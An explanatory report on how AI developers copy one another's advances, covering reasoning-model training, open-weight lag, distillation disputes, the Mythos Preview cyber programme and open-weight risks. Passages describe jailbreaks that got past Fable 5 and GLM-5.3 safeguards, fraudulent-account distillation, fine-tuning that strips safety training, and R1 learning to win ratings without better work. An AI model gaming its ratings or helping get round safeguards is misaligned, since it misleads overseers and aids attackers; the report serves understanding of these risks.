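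The main objection to Biddle is that tactics and weapons are hard to separate. The surprise at Cambrai was tactical, but it depended on tanks that could crush wire. Historians may also judge an army's tactics by whether it won, in which case good tactics will always seem to explain victory. Biddle tries to avoid this by describing the modern system in detail, so that a historian can check whether an army was using it before looking at the result. That defence is reasonable for individual battles but less helpful for whole wars, because the German army that broke through in March 1918 lost men it could not replace, and by November it had lost the war to enemies with more soldiers, guns and tanks.

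## Reasoning models: how AI developers reproduce one another's advances

The Germans knew roughly what a tank could do within a week of the first tank attack, but they took a year and a half to field their own. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI revealed a new kind of AI model and explained very little about how it worked. Its Chinese rival DeepSeek matched it four months later, in January 2025.

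### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI previewed its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 wrote out a long chain of thought, breaking the problem into steps, correcting mistakes and trying other approaches. The idea of having a model think step by step was already public. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces it to a May 2022 paper. But people had mostly prompted models to reason this way, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to do it.

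On the AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's previous model. The public at first got only a weaker version of o1, which solved 45 percent.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed rivals that o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. It also reported that accuracy kept rising, both with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the practice problems or the scoring. It hid the chains of thought and showed users only summaries, partly for "competitive advantage", since the full text would have been excellent training material for anyone trying to copy o1.

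### How DeepSeek built R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek started with a model it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). The company gave the model problems whose answers a simple program could check, either by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the model's code against tests. The model earned points for correct answers and for laying them out properly. Nobody graded the reasoning or, at this stage, gave the model examples to imitate.

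At each step the model answered 32 questions, 16 times each. The algorithm then worked out how much better or worse each answer was than the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (score − average score of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores

Suppose four answers are correct and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the four correct ones more likely and the rest less likely. It limits how far the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

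After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on the AIME had risen from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. The researchers had not taught it to check its work, but checking presumably led to more correct answers, so training reinforced that habit.

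This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer. To make R1, the researchers first trained on a few thousand tidier examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The table compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing that version from mainland China.

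| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 was as good as o1 at the mathematics and programming that DeepSeek could score automatically, but it knew far fewer facts.

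Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, for 147,000 hours of computing on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure covers only the final stages, leaving out the base model, salaries and the trial runs on a smaller model that led the researchers to go ahead at full size.

DeepSeek's researchers had also published the algorithm earlier in 2024, before September, so the four-month replication lag partly reflects work that was already under way. Several navies were likewise considering a dreadnought before Britain launched one.

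### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of replication lag in AI compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as a given open-weight model on a broad index of tests.

The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. R1's lag at release was 130 days. The lag of open-weight models grows by a day every day and drops when somebody releases a stronger one, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days, or about three months.

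Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, averages the gap on its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks (standard tests), eight of which keep their data private.

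| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average for the best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
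| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is the most worrying, since it suggests that some of the catching up is not real. Questions from public tests can get into training data. Guo and colleagues removed about six million texts from their mathematics data for this reason, but they admit their filter could not catch paraphrased questions. Developers can also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counts 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results for its earlier model Kimi K3. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

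Even indexes from the same company can give different results. Raschka used the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis because the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version. Simon Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

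The lag also varies by ability and over time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, almost ten months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek released the non-reasoning model that preceded R1. R1 cut the gap to about four months in January 2025, by Raschka's measure. In July 2026, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap was shrinking from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five after the release of Kimi K3.

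Closed developers' models also have similar scores. On 30 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), OpenAI led with 60 points, Google and Anthropic each had 57, and the best open-weight models had 54. By the autumn Anthropic was ahead, and OpenAI's and Google's models were tied in Willison's comparison. Points do not convert neatly into months, but OpenAI lost its April lead within about half a year. Keeping weights secret does not seem to make a developer better at copying. Interconnects notes that DeepSeek released a reasoning model sooner than many American companies did.

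All these figures count from the date a model becomes available to the public. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. In that case the true lag is longer, and a rival cannot easily tell by how much, a problem Britain also had with Krupp's guns in 1909.

If the lag is a few months, a developer that lets a rival go first is placed much like Britain in 1858. It can see what works and then follow. DeepSeek did this with reasoning models, but it had no equivalent of Britain's larger shipyards with which to overtake its rival.

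### How advances spread

Just knowing that something is possible removes much of a rival's doubt. OpenAI's charts showed that more reinforcement learning kept producing better results, so other companies could invest in it with less fear of wasting their money.

Publication saves rivals much more work. Guo and colleagues published their training settings, including the learning rate, and DeepSeek released R1's weights. The next company to build a reasoning model therefore had detailed instructions and a working example, neither of which OpenAI had given DeepSeek.

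People carry knowledge between companies as well. In 2023, researchers left Meta's AI laboratory to start the French developer Mistral, in what SemiAnalysis calls the "Mistral exodus". The R1 paper's author list marks five contributors as having left DeepSeek.

Rivals also buy from the same suppliers. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800 GPUs made by Nvidia, an American company whose chips DeepSeek's American competitors also use.

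Distillation does not require access to a rival's staff or documents. DeepSeek demonstrated it openly by using its 800,000 examples to train six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. These models became much better at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own.

Theft of the weights would be quicker still, but the main public accusations of 2026 were about distillation.

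### The distillation disputes

R1 raised the question of whether DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that they trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. The researchers deny intentionally including OpenAI's output in the last phase of that training.

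Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, the kind of text OpenAI had hidden when it released o1.

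Anthropic said that data attached to the requests pointed to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method when a company uses it on its own models, but complained that these companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions to build competing products.

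In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign, in a letter that Reuters obtained. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

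The US government joined in the next month, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the charge and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Some researchers saw no evidence for the charge, and some of them pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

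Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, answered with a joke. Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, he said, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by developing a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

The reply is good but not conclusive. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was already available on 9 June, which would have given Moonshot about five weeks. That is still too little time to develop such a large model from scratch. But the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days of computing in total, so a company with a nearly finished model might have had time to add some distilled material at the end.

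In September several US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, used the technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation as well (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

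Anthropic's claim that the three companies questioned Claude on a large scale seems credible, because it is specific and would be risky to publish if false. Its further claim, that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on such extraction, is much harder to establish. Anthropic has the access logs but cannot see how its rivals trained their models. It also has an interest in the answer, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

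DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its small models, so they could have helped it but are unlikely to explain its whole programme. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have contributed much more. R1-Zero is some evidence that a developer can produce strong reasoning without a stronger model to imitate, although its base model may have learned something from the answers of OpenAI's models on the web.

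### Why fighter jets are harder to copy

These lags are surprisingly short if Gilli and Gilli are right that growing complexity has made modern weapons harder to imitate. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they explain that a single-engine fighter cannot tolerate even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure. One weak component can spoil the whole aircraft, and China was behind in engines, stealth and aerospace software. They told Gady (2019) that growing complexity had also made reverse engineering much less useful.

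An AI model is also very complex, but a copy does not have to be nearly as reliable to be useful. R1 got a fifth of the AIME problems wrong and still matched the best model in the table. Its developers could test their method on a smaller model and then run the main training in days, while an engine maker has to build and test physical parts.

Gilli and Gilli attribute much of the difficulty of copying weapons to tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers gain from experience and cannot fully explain. In War on the Rocks, they quote former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

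AI developers have know-how of this sort too, but they can write more of it down. Guo and colleagues report that the limit on how much the model changes at each training step was crucial. Setting it too low hurt performance, and setting it too high could make training unstable. They also found that too much training against another model's ratings taught R1 to win high ratings without doing better work. Other developers could learn all this by reading the paper. Distillation lets them skip some of this learning, because they don't need to know how the original model acquired its skill.

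Some advantages may be harder to copy. R1's method depended on answers that a program could check, and Guo and colleagues say that reliable scoring is difficult for tasks such as writing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will have an edge in training directly on user feedback. A rival that can query a popular model still cannot easily obtain this feedback from the model's users.

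Computing power is the closest parallel to the industrial base that Gilli and Gilli describe. DeepSeek could spend so little on the last stages of R1 because it already had a base model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and the chips to train it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many. Anthropic argues that even large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, which are the kind of physical product that Gilli and Gilli say is hard to imitate. A company without these chips may be unable to match a rival's model even if it understands exactly how the rival built it.

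## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders time before rivals catch up

If rivals can reproduce most AI advances within months, a developer that gets ahead has only those months to use its lead. Anthropic trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 it withheld the model from the public and gave it to organizations whose software many others depend on, so that they could fix their security flaws before another developer had a similar model.

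Almost all software contains mistakes. A mistake that lets an attacker break in, steal data or disrupt a system is called a vulnerability, and a working method of using it is called an exploit. The software's makers fix a vulnerability by writing a patch, which users then have to install.

### Who got access

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding and exploiting serious vulnerabilities used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic argued that AI was removing the need for this expertise, and that models like its own would soon spread, perhaps to developers who would not release them safely. But a company can use the same capability to find and fix its own flaws before attackers exploit them.

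The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, even though Google competes with Anthropic to build the most advanced AI models. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

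In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### What they found and repaired

The first discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

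By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures from those scans show how much work came after finding the bugs.

| Serious open-source vulnerabilities, 22 May 2026 | Number |
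|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate of severity | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 went to maintainers unchecked because the maintainers had asked for that. Anthropic expected many more patches, since most maintainers had only just received the reports, and its count probably missed some patches released without an announcement. But many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Businesses fixing their own code were much faster, patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy.

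### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". Outsiders could not test the model, and it was unclear how much people had helped it. The complaint was fair, because Anthropic chose who could use the model and had a commercial interest in its reputation. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video had helped to spread the alarm, answered the video's critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, but was himself "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

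The British government's AI Security Institute did get to test the model. Its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, most clearly in simulated attacks that took many steps. Quinn, a journalist, pointed out that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The most thorough public assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). It treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills because the evidence for the two is very different.

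Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index for exploits and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate of this lead is rough, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier rate of progress, models would have reached the same score in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

Some critics argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, and that its public release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the comparison was partly a mix-up, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to tell the two models apart.

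The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the partners were spending far more on the search, thanks to Anthropic's $100 million, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it. In curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

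The Firefox browser presents the same difficulty. Its maker, Mozilla, used Mythos Preview to help fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering their results.

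Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The curl result is weak evidence for fewer false alarms, but outside firms found that nine in ten of the open-source reports they checked were real. Fewer false alarms would matter a good deal in practice, because Glasswing was short of people with time to check reports. So the charge of exaggeration has some merit for finding flaws but very little for exploiting them.

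### Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone, but it released one a week later. It had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before, so the safeguards were presumably almost ready on 2 June.

Anthropic launched the new model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each conversation, and if they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The classifiers also look for distillation, so Anthropic was trying to slow down its imitators as well as stop misuse. Glasswing partners got the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

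A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for one that would unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities in general and found none, although the AI Security Institute made some progress.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower one that got Fable 5 to point out several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

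Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and objects that the government had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

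The interruption also slightly weakens the American case against Moonshot, because it left the company only about two and a half weeks, rather than five, to query Fable 5 before releasing Kimi K3.

### When rivals caught up

At the start of June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Some observers thought it was already too late for this lead to matter. In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that it was no longer possible to restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

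Uren was early, because CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, was still well below the strongest closed American ones. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the gap had narrowed to four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model, from six to ten months through most of 2025.

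Then the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test involving known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym has become too easy to rank strong models, so that result means little. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came behind those two but ahead of every other model Z.ai tested.

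Z.ai also gave defenders a head start, but a very short one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security companies had the model for two weeks before Z.ai released the weights to everyone.

On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

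It may not have fully caught up. Barry based the October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag on GLM-5.3, which was released in August. Six to seven months earlier was January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

OpenAI probably caught up before Z.ai, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. When its next model, Astra, reached what OpenAI considers a "critical" level of hacking ability, OpenAI responded much as Anthropic had. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

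| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use its hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April | Selected organizations |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June, and again from 1 July | Nobody, if the safeguards worked; partners used Mythos 5 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Late August | Anyone who downloaded it |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Announced 1 September | Trusted testers at first |

### Whether the repairs could arrive in time

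Defenders had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Was that enough?

Whoever finds a vulnerability normally keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to install it. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Suppose a hospital then needs 30 days to test and install the patch. The table compares a flaw patched in the average time with one that took the full 90 days to patch.

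| | Quick repair | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers receive the report | 7 April | 22 May |
| Patch is ready | 21 April | 20 August |
| Hospital has installed it | 21 May | 19 September |
| Anyone can download GLM-5.3 | about 28 August | about 28 August |
| Result | 14 weeks to spare | 3 weeks too late |

Many flaws would be reported even later than the slow one. On 22 May, Anthropic had not yet managed to report another 827 vulnerabilities it had confirmed.

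The calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes that a flaw stays secret until the hospital has dealt with it. Anyone who reads a patch can try to work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working exploits for six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for months after a repair, but this helps little if the repair is public and a cheap model can interpret it.

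A British gas mask protected its wearer from any cloud of chlorine, but each software patch fixes only one vulnerability and may show attackers where to look on unpatched machines.

A defence could therefore be ready in time where one company controlled the software and could update its users quickly, but this was much less likely for a hospital that relied on volunteers to write the patch and a small staff to install it. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need such advanced tools, and by June about 200 organizations had them. On 27 August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

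The head start was still worth having because each flaw that defenders repaired before August left one fewer for users of GLM-5.3 to exploit. Organizations can also protect themselves without relying on a particular patch, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login. They can use GLM-5.3 to look for their own flaws, though by then attackers have it too.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

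Some weaknesses take much longer to repair than a bug in a browser. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it. If one of its algorithms fails, every program that uses it has to switch to another.

In July Anthropic published two discoveries its researchers had made with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in operation, so Anthropic could publish the details without putting anyone at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was already moving to "post-quantum" algorithms, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, and AI could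 test the candidates before everyone depended on them.

The next discoveries were more sensitive. On 5 December 2026 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American post-quantum standards were not affected. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it involved algorithms now in use.

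Secrecy gives defenders less time when two developers have made similar discoveries independently, since a third may soon do the same. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, much as they did from OpenAI's charts for reasoning models. But it would be hard to persuade thousands of organizations to replace their cryptography early without telling them they had a reason to.

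Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. If open-weight models lag as far behind in cryptography as they do in hacking, one could find the same weaknesses around June or July. Defenders may have somewhat more time, because the lag estimate compares released models and the two companies were using unreleased ones.

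## Open-weight models: capability released to everyone

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which made the model's hacking abilities available to hospitals, students and criminals, most of whom had no part in the race between AI developers.

A model's weights are ordinary computer files, so making another copy costs almost nothing. Moonshot put the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, on 27 July 2026. They come in 96 files totalling 1,561 gigabytes, according to Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, so they would fit on a two-terabyte disk.

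A developer that keeps its weights secret runs the model on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve the safeguards or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Once a developer releases the weights, it can do none of this to copies on other people's computers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that nobody can make sure every copy gets a safety update.

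Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so some safeguards are part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo this safety training. Some users weaken it by accident while adapting a model for an innocent purpose. Only one skilled group has to remove the safeguards, since it can then publish the altered model. Tse and colleagues work for Z.ai and for Concordia AI, a safety organization, so Z.ai is aware of the problem.

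### The hardware a large model needs

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for K3, and the equipment would cost about 30 million yuan (roughly $4 million), according to 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026). Smaller installations also work. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, which makes software for running models, describes eight of the newest chips as the easiest option. Hyperstack rented out 32 older chips to run K3. *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist who got K3 running on a home server.

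| Who ran or recommended it | Hardware for Kimi K3 | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 64 AI chips | About 30 million yuan to buy |
| vLLM | 8 Nvidia B300 or 8 AMD MI355X chips | Not given |
| Hyperstack | 32 Nvidia H100 chips | $64 an hour to rent |
| Hobbyist | Home server with two Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards | 3.11 tokens a second |

At the hobbyist's speed, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would take 54 minutes. Hyperstack's installation cost about $1,500 a day. It was ready one day after Moonshot published the weights, 11 minutes after Hyperstack started the software. Hyperstack has an interest in making this look easy, and its engineers were skilled. Still, a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford such an installation.

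Most people who use K3 will pay a company to run it for them, and that company can monitor them and refuse requests. Anyone who wants to avoid this needs the hardware and expertise to run the model themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta could no longer control who had them. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

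Llama 2 was far behind the closed models. In SemiAnalysis's average of four benchmarks, it scored 40 points and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024 the best open model, DeepSeek V3, scored 94, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention to Chinese open models a month later. OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight models too, but keep their strongest ones closed.

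Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that no open model before Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had scored so well against the frontier. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that K3.1 Pro was the best open model but only 13th overall in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in people's real tasks.

A company can benefit from giving away an expensive model. Three days after announcing K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that publishing the weights let Moonshot benefit from computers that other companies had paid for. Moonshot could still sell its own service, and wide use would increase its influence. American export controls have restricted Chinese developers'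 access to advanced chips since 2022, which makes this strategy more attractive to them.

Governments also see a political advantage. At a 2026 conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and warned against a new historical injustice in AI. In the United States, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published an open letter on 24 July urging Washington not to restrict open weights too early. Four days later, the letter had 133 signatories, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026). They included OpenAI, although its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

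Anthropic did not sign. It has warned about misuse of open models, but it also loses customers to them. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run these models.

### The case for openness

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) find in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models have significant benefits for innovation, competition, transparency and the distribution of decision-making power. The benefit to competition is the easiest to see. Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and any company with enough chips can offer K3.1 Pro for less than Moonshot does.

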